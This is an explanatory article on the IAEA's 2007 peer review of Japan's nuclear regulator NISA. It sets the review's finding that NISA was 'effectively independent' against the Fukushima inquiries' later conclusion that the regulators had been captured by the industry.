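# The IAEA's 2007 Peer Review of Japan's Nuclear Regulator and Regulatory Independence before Fukushima

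## Japan's nuclear regulators and the IAEA's review service

From 2001 to 2012, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated the safety of Japan's nuclear power plants from within the ministry that also promoted nuclear power. In June 2007, at the Japanese government's request, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear organisation in Vienna, organised a review of NISA by senior regulators from nine other countries. In the published report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the team judged NISA "effectively independent" of the part of the ministry that made energy policy. Five years later, after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, an inquiry set up by Japan's parliament found that the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had amounted to "regulatory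 capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. NISA was part of the same ministry at the time of both findings. Either one of the two groups was wrong or they were assessing different things, and there are reasons to support both explanations.

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off all electrical power, including the batteries, at Units 1, 2 and 4 of Fukushima Daiichi and left Unit 3 with limited battery power for a time. Operators could not inject water to cool the fuel, so the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and escaping hydrogen caused three explosions. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a study by about 180 experts that the IAEA published in 2015, found that TEPCO had based its emergency procedures on the assumption that a unit could always draw alternating current from its own supply or from a neighbouring unit. The Japanese authorities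 had recommended, but never required, preparations for accidents worse than the plant's design allowed for.

### Who regulated what

The industry minister's power to license reactors was older than NISA. The prime minister approved reactor licences until 1978. That year, after a radiation incident aboard the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* had damaged public confidence, parliament gave the licensing of commercial power reactors to the Minister of International Trade and Industry, whose ministry was already responsible for developing nuclear power. Parliament also created the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) as a separate advisory body. This history comes from the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to the 2015 study.

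Two events then shaped the system that the 2007 team saw. On 30 September 1999 an uncontrolled chain reaction at a small fuel fabrication plant in Tokaimura killed two workers and exposed hundreds of other workers and residents to radiation. The operator, JCO, had used faulty procedures. The Science and Technology Agency, which regulated such plants, had also failed to assess the hazards properly when it licensed this one, and its inspections had missed breaches of the licence. The government responded by moving the NSC from that agency to the Prime Minister's Office and raising its staff from 20 to 92. Parliament passed a law on nuclear emergencies and amended the reactor law to require regular checks of operating procedures and to protect employees who reported violations.

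The government created NISA on 6 January 2001 as part of a reorganisation it had been planning since before Tokaimura, mainly to cut costs and make the central administration more efficient, although some of the measures were meant to strengthen nuclear safety. The trade ministry became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and NISA opened inside it. NISA took over the regulation of fuel plants like the one at Tokaimura, along with about 90 staff of the Science and Technology Agency, who made up roughly a third of its first 260 people. The reform therefore brought more of nuclear regulation under the ministry in charge of energy supply. The old arrangement was hardly more independent, since the Science and Technology Agency had also served as secretariat to the commission that directed national policy on developing nuclear energy.

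In 2002 the public learned that TEPCO had falsified safety records at its nuclear plants. According to the IAEA, parliament passed a law in an extraordinary session that autumn creating the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a technical body to work alongside NISA. It also amended the reactor law to require operators to include quality assurance in their safety programmes and inspectors to check it. After both Tokaimura and the TEPCO affair, Japan added bodies, staff and checks but left licensing power with the industry minister.

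By 2007 five organisations mattered most to nuclear regulation in Japan. The staff numbers below come from the 2007 mission report and from Japan's national report of the same year under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty whose members review one another's safety arrangements.

| Body | Place in government | Work | Staff on nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| METI | Ministry | Energy supply, including nuclear power; its minister granted and revoked reactor licences | – |
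| Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE) | Agency within METI | Energy policy and the promotion of nuclear energy | – |
| NISA | "Special" agency attached to ANRE | Examined licence applications and inspected plants on the minister's behalf | About 350, of whom about 100 worked at nuclear sites |
| NSC | Cabinet Office | Wrote safety guides, reviewed NISA's licensing work and supervised its later regulation | Five commissioners and about 100 staff |
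| JNES | Public corporation under METI | Technical support for NISA and some of the inspections | 420 to 460 |

A company that wanted to build a reactor applied to the METI minister. NISA examined the site and the basic design, and the minister then sent the results to two commissions in the Cabinet Office. The Atomic Energy Commission gave an opinion on peaceful use, planning and finance. The NSC separately examined radiation hazards and the applicant's technical competence, and held a public hearing near the site. Officials called this second examination the "double check". Before issuing the licence, the METI minister had to consider the NSC's opinion and obtain the science minister's consent. NISA's officials did most of the work, but the law gave the METI minister the power to issue and revoke licences and to order safety measures.

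The double check was less independent than its name suggests, at least on the technical criteria, because NISA judged applications by guides that the NSC had written, and the NSC then reviewed the outcome. Such a review is more likely to catch an error in applying a guide than an error in the guide itself, such as an underestimated hazard. After a licence was issued, the NSC received quarterly reports from NISA and could question operators and their contractors directly. It could also investigate complaints from plant employees. According to the Government of Japan, the NSC had looked into 6 such complaints by the end of March 2007, and METI had looked into 33.

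### Independence and capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery or a change in the law. A regulator may depend on companies for information, share their view of what is feasible, or avoid rules that critics could use against the industry, and each decision may look reasonable on its own.

A regulator can be independent in law without being independent in practice, and vice versa. It is legally independent if the law separates it from those who promote the industry, and independent in practice if it makes decisions free from their pressure. An agency with its own statute and budget may still defer to the companies it oversees, while an office inside a ministry may decide freely for years because no minister chooses to interfere, though it has little protection if one does. Readers can check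 legal independence in the statutes, but evidence of independence in practice, if there is any, is in the history of particular decisions, such as what the regulator proposed, who objected, and what it dropped.

The standard the IAEA team applied in 2007 does not separate the two very clearly. Paragraph 2.2 of GS-R-1, the IAEA's safety standard on legal and governmental infrastructure, calls for a regulator "effectively independent of organizations or bodies charged with the promotion of nuclear technologies". The regulator must be equally independent of those responsible for nuclear facilities, which in Japan meant TEPCO and the other power companies. The stated purpose is to let regulators judge and enforce "without pressure from interests that may conflict with safety".

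The evidence a reviewer needs depends on how the word "effectively" is read. Taken with the stated purpose, it seems to set a demanding test of practice, because a reviewer would have to find out whether pressure had altered any decisions. But it can also be read as relaxing the requirement, so that the regulator need not be a separate body in law as long as its functions are separate in effect. On that reading, an organisation chart, a statement of duties and some interviews may be enough.

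The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its members to ensure "effective separation" between regulating and promoting nuclear energy. Japan's government told the other members that the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) met this obligation. It argued that NISA was a special organisation dedicated to safety regulation, that it carried out its policies independently of the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE), and that the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) supervised and audited it from outside the ministry. The IAEA's 2007 review team noted a further safeguard: the law required the minister to put safety first when it conflicted with promotion.

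These arguments have some weight, but they mostly concern the relation between NISA and ANRE. Both answered to the same minister, who had to promote nuclear power and also punish the companies that produced it. NISA's staffing is another reason for doubt. The IAEA team described two career tracks. Generalists joined METI from university and rotated through its departments, so an official might work on safety for three years and then move elsewhere in the ministry. Specialists joined in mid-career, mostly from the private sector, including manufacturers and plant operators. Regulators in many countries recruit from industry because it has the expertise, and neither track proves that anyone let these ties influence a decision. Together, though, the two tracks connected NISA's staff to both of the groups from which GS-R-1 required independence.

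### How an IRRS mission works

The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) is a peer review in which officials from other countries' regulators assess the host country's regulator. The IAEA created it in 2006 by combining several older services, and the first full-scope mission went to France that year, so the method was still new when the team arrived in Tokyo. The IAEA's *IRRS home* page counts 149 missions from 2006 to 2024. The procedure has since become more detailed, but the main stages up to the report were the same for the mission to Japan.

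A review mission begins with a formal request from the government, now usually made two or three years ahead. The IAEA may suggest a mission but cannot impose one. The host and the IAEA then agree on the scope. A full mission covers the legal framework, emergency preparedness, and the regulator's organisation, management, licensing, inspection, enforcement and regulations. A government may ask to leave out particular agencies or facilities, but under the current rules it should justify doing so.

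Next the host assesses itself. Its officials answer sets of questions based on the IAEA's safety standards, attach supporting documents, identify weaknesses and draw up an action plan. This usually takes more than nine months, and the material has to reach the reviewers in English two months before they travel. The IAEA's 2013 guidelines, since replaced by its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), describe the mission as a "peer verification of the host's self-assessment findings". A team that has read several hundred pages of answers can ask much better questions than one that hasn't. But the regulator under review has supplied most of the evidence, so anything its officials don't see as a problem, or prefer not to write down, will come up only if a reviewer thinks to ask about it.

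The team leader and IAEA staff meet the host six to nine months before the mission to agree on the programme, including which policy questions to discuss. The IAEA chooses the reviewers in consultation with the host. A typical mission today has 12 to 21 reviewers, mostly senior regulators who know from their own work how licensing and inspection should run. They are also colleagues of the people they review and may one day host a mission themselves.

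The visit lasts roughly one to two weeks. Reviewers check the written answers by interviewing the regulator's staff and other officials, and they accompany inspectors to at least some facilities. They write a preliminary report during the visit. The host comments on its factual accuracy, and the IAEA completes the final version some weeks later, usually without changing the findings. Under the 2013 guidelines, the IAEA published the report after 90 days unless the host had already published it or asked to keep it restricted.

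Findings come in three grades, which the IAEA's *Frequently Asked Questions* page defines:

- A recommendation is for cases where something that the IAEA's safety requirements call for is missing, incomplete or inadequately implemented. It tells the responsible body what it "should" do.
- A suggestion points to a possible improvement where the reviewers have found no breach of the requirements. It tells the body what it "should consider" doing.
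- A good practice is an arrangement better than those generally found elsewhere, and worth copying.

By these definitions, a suggestion about a regulator's independence implies that the country already meets the requirement. But the definitions date from after the mission to Japan. The 2007 team put the distinction more loosely, writing that its recommendations and suggestions showed where improvements were "necessary or desirable". The 2007 report also warns against judging a regulator by the number of findings or comparing the numbers between countries.

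Two to four years later, the host country may invite a follow-up mission to check what has been done about each recommendation and suggestion. According to the IAEA, reviewers on follow-up missions between 2018 and 2022 closed just under 85 per cent of 669 such items, with rates ranging from 50 to 98 per cent between countries. These figures measure how far governments acted on the advice they were given, and exclude any issue the first team did not raise.

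The 2007 mission report describes the IRRS as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and calls it a "mutual learning mechanism" that accepts different ways of organising a regulator. Yet the objectives in the same document include giving the host an "objective evaluation" of its practices against international standards, and the IAEA's current page presents a mission as an adequate indicator of how effective national oversight is. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. A government that receives a favourable evaluation can cite it as proof that its regulator is sound, even though the preface says the review is not an audit.

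The advice is also not binding. The IAEA's safety standards bind the agency in its own work and states in activities covered by an assistance agreement with it, but otherwise each state decides whether to adopt them. Reviewers cannot compel a witness or fine a regulator that ignores a recommendation. Many governments wanted to keep the advice non-binding even after Fukushima. Ahram Online's *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* reported in 2011 that the IAEA put more stress on the voluntary nature of its new safety proposals with each draft, amid resistance to mandatory outside inspections.

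## What the 2007 mission examined and concluded

The review of NISA ran from 25 to 30 June 2007. André-Claude Lacoste, the president of France's nuclear safety authority, led a team of ten regulators from nine countries, with Jukka Laaksonen of Finland as his deputy. The others came from Britain, Canada, China, France, Germany, Mexico, South Korea and the United States, and two IAEA staff members coordinated the work.

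Japan asked for a review limited to nuclear power plants and excluding radiation protection, although NISA also wanted the team to look at how the agency informed the public. The team divided the subject into eight areas, from legislation to NISA's internal management. These did not include emergency preparedness, which is a standard part of a full mission today.

### How the team gathered its evidence

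As in any IRRS mission, most of the evidence came from the regulator, including its self-assessment and a collection of laws and internal documents. A small advance team visited Tokyo from 5 to 8 February to check this material and choose topics for June. In the main mission, Japanese officials opened each session with a presentation, the reviewers commented, and the two sides discussed the topic. Lacoste's group took the organisational questions and Laaksonen's group took the technical ones. Together they covered twelve topics in three days.

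The February programme had listed "effective independence of the regulatory body" as a separate proposed topic. In June it was part of "institutional matters", a two-and-a-half-hour session on the Monday afternoon that also had to cover the NSC and JNES. The team had asked NISA to prepare specific examples of its dealings with METI, ANRE and the other bodies. These could have been the best available evidence of independence in practice, especially if any involved a disagreement. But the IAEA report's chapter on the subject describes none, so a reader cannot tell what NISA presented or how hard the reviewers pressed.

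The advance team had seen the danger of relying on presentations. It wrote that the reviewers would need "sufficient contact with reality" and should meet outside organisations to confirm what NISA had told them. It named local inspectors' offices, ANRE, METI, plant operators, local governments and non-governmental organisations as candidates, and then settled the list in discussion with NISA. The final list had eight entries:

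- the NSC, JNES and ANRE
- a METI advisory subcommittee on nuclear safety, represented by one of its members, Dr Madarame
- TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and NISA's inspectors' office there
- the Federation of Electric Power Companies and the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, both industry bodies

The team's list of meetings included none with local governments or non-governmental organisations, and no separate one with METI's leadership. The team did not explain why. Outsiders might not have known about pressure inside the ministry, but they had less reason than anyone on the list to share NISA's view of itself.

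All these visits took place on Thursday 28 June. Four reviewers spent the day at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power plant, watching NISA's inspectors at work, while the rest held interviews in Tokyo. According to the programme, the four included Ian Grant of Canada and Charles-Antoine Louet of France, the two reviewers assigned to the chapter on legislation and independence. They therefore missed the interview with ANRE, the agency from which they had to judge NISA's independence. Their colleagues could tell them about it, but the team had little time to reconsider its findings before finishing the draft the next morning.

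NISA received the draft at 12:30 p.m. on Friday and spent the afternoon discussing it. The reviewers began going through NISA's comments at 8:00 a.m. on Saturday, discussed the draft until noon and presented their conclusions that afternoon. The published report does not show what changed as a result or whether NISA commented on the wording about independence.

### The wording on independence

The team made 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions and identified 17 good practices. Among other things, it recommended wider access to plants for inspectors and suggested more work on accidents beyond the design basis. Its judgement on independence opens Suggestion 1: "NISA is effectively independent from ANRE, in correspondence with the GS-R-1." The team added that the situation "could be reflected in the legislation more clearly in future".

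This advice is odd because it combines a favourable finding with a mild wish and does not specify who should act. It also compares NISA with only one other body. The team acknowledged that METI promoted nuclear energy too, but did not judge whether NISA was independent of the minister or the ministry as a whole. Nor did it judge NISA's independence from the power companies, even though the GS-R-1 requirement it had quoted in full just above the suggestion covers them.

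The team also gave weak reasons for its finding about independence in practice. It cited the minister's legal duty to put safety first and METI's strategic plan, which was based on that priority. Both concern what METI had promised to do. The team may have learned more in its interviews, but its report cited no decision in which safety and promotion had conflicted and safety had prevailed. The legal texts were also ambiguous, since the law that created NISA had attached it to ANRE.

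The team was firmer about the overlap between NISA and the NSC. It found that the law defined the duties of Japan's nuclear bodies but that these duties "seem intertwined". In Recommendation 1, which headed its list of five priorities, the team asked for the roles of NISA and the NSC to be clarified, especially in producing safety guides. In Recommendation 9, it asked NISA to take "major responsibility" for developing regulations and guides. The team did not propose separating NISA from METI in any of its 45 findings.

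The 2007 team asked for clearer roles but considered NISA independent enough already. Later accounts have often claimed otherwise. In June 2011, The Japan Times published questions and answers about NISA, explaining why the government now wanted to remove it from METI. The newspaper quoted an IAEA team that had just visited Japan and had called for "regulatory independence and clarity of roles" in all circumstances. It then said the IAEA had given Japan "the same advice in 2007", when an earthquake struck Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. That was correct about roles but not about independence, and the 2007 team had left Japan before the earthquake.

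In its 2015 history of Japan's regulatory framework, the IAEA wrote that the 2007 mission had "commended" Japan for updating its laws after incidents. This is accurate, since the team had listed these updates as its first good practice.

The reviewers examined NISA's position within METI and judged that it met the standard, so the question is why they did not see a problem. The mistaken claim that the IAEA told Japan to take NISA out of METI changes the lesson of the case, because it implies that the mission found the problem and the government ignored it.

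### What the team noticed

The IAEA report contains several observations that could have led a reviewer to ask whether NISA was free from pressure. The table lists each one with the advice the team attached to it.

| What the team recorded | What it advised |
|---|---|
| Career officials moved between NISA and other parts of METI, usually after two or three years | Suggestion: consider different rotation patterns, particularly for senior managers |
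| The government planned to cut administrative staff by 5 per cent over five years | Recommendation: draw up a plan showing the minimum staff NISA needed |
| Operators had in some cases planned cover-ups of past events | Suggestion: encourage open reporting |
| Events abroad, or events that attracted little public attention, had usually led to no countermeasures | Recommendation: make sure that operators learn from other plants |
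| NISA had a clear legal basis for closing a plant with faulty equipment, but a less clear one for closing a badly run plant | Recommendation: clarify the authority |
| NISA had no arrangements for resolving internal disputes and no formal system for staff to raise concerns | None |
| NISA and the two commissions that checked its licensing work had never taken conflicting positions | None |

The team treated almost all of this as a management issue. It described the rotation of officials as a "temporary loss" of expertise, because they might return to NISA, and it worried about continuity. It did not ask whether an official who expected to return to the ministry's energy side would hesitate to challenge it. It also noted that NISA had been "quite successful" in defending its staff numbers in yearly negotiations with the ministry that controlled them.

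The team emphasised the positive response to the cover-ups. After they became known, METI ordered an investigation of the whole energy industry, and extensive interviews with employees revealed many unreported events. The team called this "a most positive example" of fact-finding. It also praised the complaints system for plant employees, which had exposed failings by operators, including TEPCO's falsification of data. NISA told the reviewers that it had seen no sign of further cover-ups since improving its inspections and placing inspectors at the plants.

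These facts show that inspectors had missed deliberate deception and that the authorities had needed employees to tell them about it, though they can also fairly be read as showing a regulator learning from its mistakes. NISA's assurance that the practice had stopped was weak evidence, because NISA would not have seen signs of events that were successfully hidden.

NISA's lack of a formal way to handle internal dissent may have mattered more than the team thought. *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021), a commentary first published in Japanese in December 2011, lists it among three root causes of the Fukushima accident. Some experts had reportedly objected to the tsunami heights that plants had to withstand, and Morimoto and Sawada argued that a formal review of such objections could have led NISA to revise the heights sooner.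 They contrasted NISA with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where employees can submit a differing professional opinion in writing, have a panel review it and appeal the result. A regulator with such a procedure also keeps a file of disagreements that a visiting team could use to judge its independence in practice.

### Too close to industry, or too distant?

The reviewers said that NISA's "relationship management" programme "reflects best practice", and this is the part of the report that is hardest to reconcile with later accusations of regulatory capture. The programme covered NISA's dealings with the public, the media and the companies it regulated. NISA's director general met the presidents of the power companies, and other officials met the companies' nuclear managers every two months. Inspectors carried a pocket handbook with ten rules for building mutual trust with plant staff.

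The reviewers also had the impression that NISA tended to "direct and overrule" operators instead of listening to them, and that it made many detailed decisions itself. In two of their suggestions, they asked NISA to build more trust and understanding with the industry. On this evidence, NISA's fault was being too domineering.

A regulator can overrule a company on the details of a welding inspection and still give way on an expensive question, such as how large a tsunami to prepare for. NISA's inspections had long concentrated on whether equipment met its specifications, and an agency that works this way will issue many small orders. The number of those orders is little evidence of who prevails when a new requirement would cost the industry a great deal, and the team did not examine any dispute of that kind. The reviewers may also have been mistaken, since they spent only a few days with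 officials who knew they were under review.

The standard also made the reviewers more likely to approve. GS-R-1 calls for "mutual understanding and respect" between regulator and operator, in a relationship that is frank and open yet formal. The reviewers could easily count regular meetings and a trust-building handbook as evidence of this. The requirement for formality might have led them to ask what NISA's director general and the company presidents said in their meetings, but the report does not describe any of those meetings.

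### The earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

On 16 July 2007, 18 days after the four reviewers visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a strong earthquake struck about 16 kilometres from the plant. The four reactors that were running or starting up shut down automatically. A transformer caught fire, and a very small amount of radioactive material escaped into the sea and the air. According to the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010), instruments at the base of Unit 1 recorded a horizontal acceleration of 680 gal (centimetres per second squared), but its designers had assumed a maximum of 273 gal. TEPCO later found about 3,600 defects at the site, 85 of them important for safety.

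At Japan's request, the IAEA sent six specialists from 6 to 10 August. *Preliminary Findings and Lessons Learned from the 16 July 2007 Earthquake* (2007) covers the strength of the shaking compared with the design, the damage to the plant, and the operator's response, but not NISA's independence. The specialists concluded that the plant had "behaved in a safe manner", probably because cautious assumptions at other stages of the design had made up for the underestimated earthquake. They warned that nobody had yet examined the reactor vessels or the fuel.

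People have understandably confused the two missions. Both took place in the summer of 2007 and involved Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and Philippe Jamet, the IAEA director who led the August team, had given the closing remarks at the June review. The IAEA's seismic experts returned in January and December 2008 for what the Japanese government called follow-up missions, but none of the three seismic visits followed up the June review of NISA.

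The earthquake was still relevant to that review because it showed that Japan's licensing system had approved the world's largest nuclear plant based on a serious underestimate of a natural hazard. NISA had inherited this mistake, as the plant's seven units had entered service between 1985 and 1997. The NSC had also issued stricter seismic guidelines in September 2006, and operators were already rechecking their plants against them. But the June team had mainly studied procedures, which can be clear and well documented even when they rely on a wrong number. The IAEA's final report on NISA, issued on 20 December 2007, five months after the earthquake, did not mention it.

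### NISA's response and the missing follow-up

NISA described its response in its September 2010 national report to the other members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In its summary of the mission, NISA repeated the reviewers' three main findings, which were largely favourable, and their praise for the "open, transparent and learning attitude" of its staff. It listed none of the 28 recommendations and suggestions there, but told readers where to find the full report on METI's website.

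The Government of Japan reported that an advisory subcommittee had turned the team's advice into a list of issues and that NISA was working through them. Several of NISA's later changes fit the recommendations. It issued guidelines on human error in February 2008, opened a training centre that April, and introduced a new inspection system in January 2009. The mission may have contributed to these changes, but it was not the only cause, because NISA had begun to review its inspections in 2005. NISA's budget, most of which went to JNES, fell from 37.6 billion yen in fiscal year 2008 to 32.6 billion in 2010.

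Little seems to have changed on independence. In the 2010 report, NISA again argued that it was a dedicated safety organisation and made its decisions without ANRE's involvement, although it acknowledged that it took some of them to the minister. It was still attached to ANRE, and it reported no amendment of the kind envisaged in Suggestion 1.

NISA also remained confident about the older plants. It explained that operators' periodic safety reviews did not cover plant design, and that Japan had no general system for "back-fitting" (bringing existing plants up to new requirements). It argued that the plants had been designed with a sufficient safety margin and said it reassessed them whenever new knowledge about design emerged. NISA did require operators to take the lessons of the 2007 earthquake into account in their seismic checks. But Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had withstood the earthquake because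 of its safety margins, and NISA could take that as reassurance rather than a warning.

A follow-up mission would have tested these claims. At their previous review meeting, the members of the Convention had given Japan the task of drawing up an action plan and preparing for such a mission. Japan planned to invite the team back in February 2010 but postponed the visit, arguing that it would be more effective once NISA had carried out the subcommittee's proposals. This argument is reasonable up to a point, because reviewers who come too early will find most of the work unfinished. However, NISA gave no new date, and waiting until everything is ready removes outside pressure that might have sped up the work.

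Changes at the top of NISA cannot have helped. Kenkichi Hirose, the director general who had received the team in June 2007, left the following month. By the time of the planned follow-up, NISA had its second new head since the mission, although both successors had taken part in the preparatory meetings as deputies. Morimoto and Sawada pointed out that NISA changed its director general about every two years, while the heads of the French and American regulators served for five or six. Writing in the autumn of 2011, they also complained that the 2007 review had been limited in scope and that Japan had still not applied for the follow-up. When the tsunami reached Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, more than three years after the final report, no IAEA team had returned to check what NISA had done about any of the 28 items.

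## What the Fukushima investigations found

### Powers and access

Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), the first commission of its kind that it had created, to investigate the accident. Unlike an IAEA review team, NAIIC could demand documents. By law it could request records and ask parliament to use its own investigative powers to obtain them. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) describes how NAIIC used this right against NISA, which had failed to answer several requests for evidence about its dealings with the power companies.

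NAIIC had ten members and about six months for its investigation, while the IAEA's 2007 team, also of ten, had six days for its review. NAIIC interviewed or heard 1,167 people for more than 900 hours and made nine visits to nuclear plants. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) reports that 38 key witnesses appeared at NAIIC's 19 public meetings. Kiyoshi Kurokawa chaired NAIIC, so he is not a neutral judge of its work.

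The 2007 reviewers had to compare a whole regulatory system with a standard, whereas NAIIC already knew which reactors had melted and that they had lost power. It could therefore work backwards to the decisions that had left them unprotected.

The Cabinet had set up a separate committee in May 2011 under Yotaro Hatamura, a professor emeritus of the University of Tokyo. It interviewed 772 people for a total of about 1,479 hours, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Introduction*. Its interviews averaged nearly two hours per person, compared with less than 50 minutes at NAIIC. However, the committee interviewed people only with their consent, and officials from various ministries worked in its secretariat.

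A third inquiry, the Independent Investigation Commission, was sponsored by a private foundation, the Rebuild Japan Initiative, and published its findings in February 2012. A ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022) described it as "a crisis investigation rather than an accident investigation". The 2012 inquiry mainly examined how Japan's leaders had governed in an emergency, so it bears less directly on NISA's independence.

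Of the Fukushima investigations, only the IAEA's 2015 study discussed the 2007 mission in any detail. NAIIC's published conclusions and summary of findings do not mention the mission. The government's committee invited the mission's leader, André-Claude Lacoste, and four other foreign experts to comment on its interim report in February 2012.

### NAIIC's case for capture

NAIIC concluded that Japan's nuclear regulators were a "typical example of 'regulatory capture'" and that their oversight of the industry had effectively ceased. It found that regulators and companies shared an interest in keeping existing reactors running. Both had assured the public that the plants were safe, and a strict new requirement might force a shutdown or help opponents in court. The companies negotiated through the Federation of Electric Power Companies, one of the two industry bodies the 2007 team had met.

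Some of the clearest evidence comes from the seismic checks that followed the 2006 guidelines of the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC). The checks were also meant to cover tsunami risk, and the final reports were due in June 2009. TEPCO's first interim report covered only the reactor building and seven other important items at Unit 5 of Fukushima Daiichi, and NISA accepted it. TEPCO then decided internally to postpone the final deadline to January 2016, and NISA did not hold it to the original date. TEPCO had learned that many parts needed strengthening, but by March 2011 it had added no reinforcements to Units 1 to 3.

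NAIIC found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, and that one higher than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores. This information did not show how likely such a tsunami was, but it gave NISA good reason to examine the estimate closely. NISA had instead accepted the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method of calculating wave heights without checking its validity, although the power companies had been improperly involved in developing it. NISA neither published its evaluations of the tsunami defences nor kept records of them.

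Evidence about the likelihood of a large tsunami came later, in 2008, when the IAEA reported that TEPCO had made two new estimates of wave height. One applied a government research body's earthquake forecast and gave more than 15 metres. The other, based on a study of a tsunami in the year 869, gave about 9 metres. TEPCO regarded the second estimate as unreliable because the underlying model was unfinished. It asked the civil engineers' society to examine the first, and that review was still under way when the tsunami struck in 2011.

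TEPCO had taken some account of tsunami risk. It raised its design height from 3.1 to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009, and moved seawater pumps higher each time. It also drilled for traces of the 869 tsunami, and the highest deposits it found were at 4 metres. These steps make it harder to argue that TEPCO knew a disaster was coming, but they do not explain why it took no interim precautions while experts debated the larger estimates, or why NISA did not insist on any.

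NAIIC's summary has less evidence on staff movement. It describes "incestuous relationships" between regulators and business and recommends a strict "no-return rule" for the new regulator's personnel, but does not trace individual careers. A commentator quoted by Scientific American pointed out that *amakudari*, the custom of officials retiring into prominent jobs in the public or private sector, is not specific to Japan.

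NAIIC put more weight on expertise, writing that the regulators' lack of it "resulted in 'regulatory capture'". The IAEA also found that NISA depended on the operators' knowledge. Such a regulator may be unable to challenge a company's calculations even if it wants to.

### Preparing for a loss of power, 1992–2011

The most extensive evidence concerns station blackout, the loss of a plant's alternating-current power. In 1990 the NSC endorsed a guideline under which long blackouts did not need to be considered, and a working group later discussed revising it. The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) reports that in October 1992 the NSC's secretariat asked the power companies to "write a composition" explaining why plants need not prepare for blackouts of more than 30 minutes. TEPCO replied that properly managed plants would be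 safe enough, and the working group included text written by TEPCO in its report.

The working group's 1993 report acknowledged that a blackout lasting many hours might damage a reactor core. But it concluded that plants had sufficient protection because Japan's power supplies were so reliable, and the guideline stayed as it was. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the NSC when the request became public in 2012, apologised for the companies' part in the drafting. He had met the 2007 review team as a METI adviser.

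NAIIC describes what looks like the same request but attributes it to NISA. If it is the same request, the attribution is wrong, because NISA did not exist until 2001. The episode is still strong evidence of capture, since a regulatory body asked the companies to supply the reasons for a decision it seems to have already made. But that body was the NSC, which the government presented in 2007 as an outside check on NISA.

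The NSC took a similar approach to severe accidents, those worse than a plant's design allows for. In May 1992 it said that existing rules made such accidents practically impossible "from an engineering viewpoint" and that companies should prepare for them voluntarily. That July, the trade ministry asked the companies to do so. Between 1994 and 2002, TEPCO added measures such as venting systems, which release pressure from the containment around a reactor. The NSC had based its 1992 judgment on calculations that covered equipment failures and human errors but left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

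The 2007 reviewers noticed much of this. They recorded that companies took precautions against severe accidents voluntarily, and that Japan had no legal requirements for such accidents because officials considered the plants "adequately safe as ensured by preventive measures". In Suggestion 8, they advised NISA to continue developing a systematic approach to severe accidents, with more use of probabilistic analysis, but they set no deadline.

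The IAEA wrote in 2015 that "no effective action was taken". In NAIIC's slightly different account, the regulators began to favour binding rules on severe accidents in 2010, in line with practice abroad, and the companies lobbied hard to slow the change. NISA may therefore have been moving in the direction the reviewers suggested, but it had imposed no such rules by the time of the accident.

The tsunami peaked at 15:37 on 11 March and cut off all power at Unit 1. Planners had expected batteries to last four to six hours in a blackout, long enough to restore the main supply, but the tsunami had flooded Unit 1's batteries too. TEPCO's later analysis indicates that the water in the reactor had dropped far enough to expose the fuel by about 18:10, and that fuel damage began around 18:50.

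Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a backup cooling system that operators needed to check and control after the power failed. TEPCO had no manual for this situation, and its training simulator did not include the condenser. Workers also had to vent the containment by torchlight, with no procedure for venting without power and with diagrams missing from the accident manual. They succeeded at about 14:30 the next day, almost 20 hours after the fuel damage began. Hydrogen blew up the reactor building an hour later. NAIIC concluded that, with so little preparation and training, nobody could have changed the course of events once all power was lost.

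Acting on Suggestion 8 might not have changed this if NISA had followed it narrowly, because the industry decided in 2010 to keep external events out of its safety assessments. But portable pumps and power supplies are useful whatever causes a blackout, and there was time to install them. After the 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO took less than four years to build earthquake-resistant emergency centres and equip its plants with fire engines. Workers at Fukushima Daiichi relied on both in March 2011. France's power company had gone further after a flood at its Le Blayais plant in 1999, fitting watertight doors and sealing openings at other sites.

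### How the IAEA revised its judgement

The IAEA's 2011 fact-finding team called for regulatory independence as a general principle but did not say whether the 2007 team had been mistaken about NISA.

The IAEA was more direct in 2015. It quoted the sentence calling NISA "effectively independent" and then wrote that, in retrospect, NISA had evidently "lacked the requisite de jure independence" from those who promoted nuclear energy, because it was a department of METI and subordinate to the minister. The 2007 team had known about this arrangement, but the IAEA did not explain why its reviewers had found it acceptable.

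In a separate analysis of human and organisational factors, which went beyond legal independence, the IAEA found signs that NISA and the NSC had lacked "effective independence" from the industry. This does not strictly contradict the 2007 finding, which concerned only independence from the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE).

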